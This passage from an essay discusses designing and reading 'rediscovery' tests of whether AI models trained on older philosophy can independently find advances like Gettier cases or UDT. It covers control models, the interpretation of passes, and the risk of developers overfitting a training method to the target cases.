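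Finally, both tests need a control model. For the Gettier test, this would be a model of the same size that was also trained on the philosophy of the next ten years. If the control couldn't construct a new Gettier case even with the leading prompt, the main model's failure would show only that both models were too small.

### What a pass would be worth

A pass on Gettier would be easier to interpret than a pass on UDT, because many philosophers reject the choices that UDT recommends. Rediscovering UDT would show that a model can invent an influential theory, but not that it can find a correct one.

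The test could also fail a model for doing better than the historical philosopher. A model with knowledge only up to 1962 might object that knowledge doesn't have necessary and sufficient conditions and that philosophers should stop looking for them. It would get no credit for matching Gettier, although some philosophers now think his successors were wrong to look for such conditions. AInstein's results suggest that this could happen often, since most of the proposals the judge considered successful differed from the published ones. The Einstein Test allows for a better answer than the historical one, and physicists can compare theories by experiment. Philosophers would have to judge an original answer on its merits, which is the difficulty a rediscovery test is supposed to avoid.

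Asking the question may also have been most of the discovery. Gettier's answer was short, but many able people had accepted the definition without asking whether it was right. The series of prompts partly measures whether a model can find the question itself, but even the open prompt gives the model the definition and invites it to look for mistakes. If researchers gave no prompt and left the topic open, the model would be very unlikely to hit on any particular advance, however good it was at philosophy.

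Even a model that passed after the open prompt would have shown skill at only one problem. A model that found Gettier's cases might still be bad at constructing theories. People also want to rely on a different model, one that has read everything up to the present. The training method would carry over to that model, but a developer who kept adjusting the method until a model found Gettier's cases might only have made the model good at finding those cases. Testers can guard against this by keeping some of the target advances secret, as the committee in the Einstein Test does. For that they would need many advances that philosophers agree on, and philosophy probably doesn't have enough.
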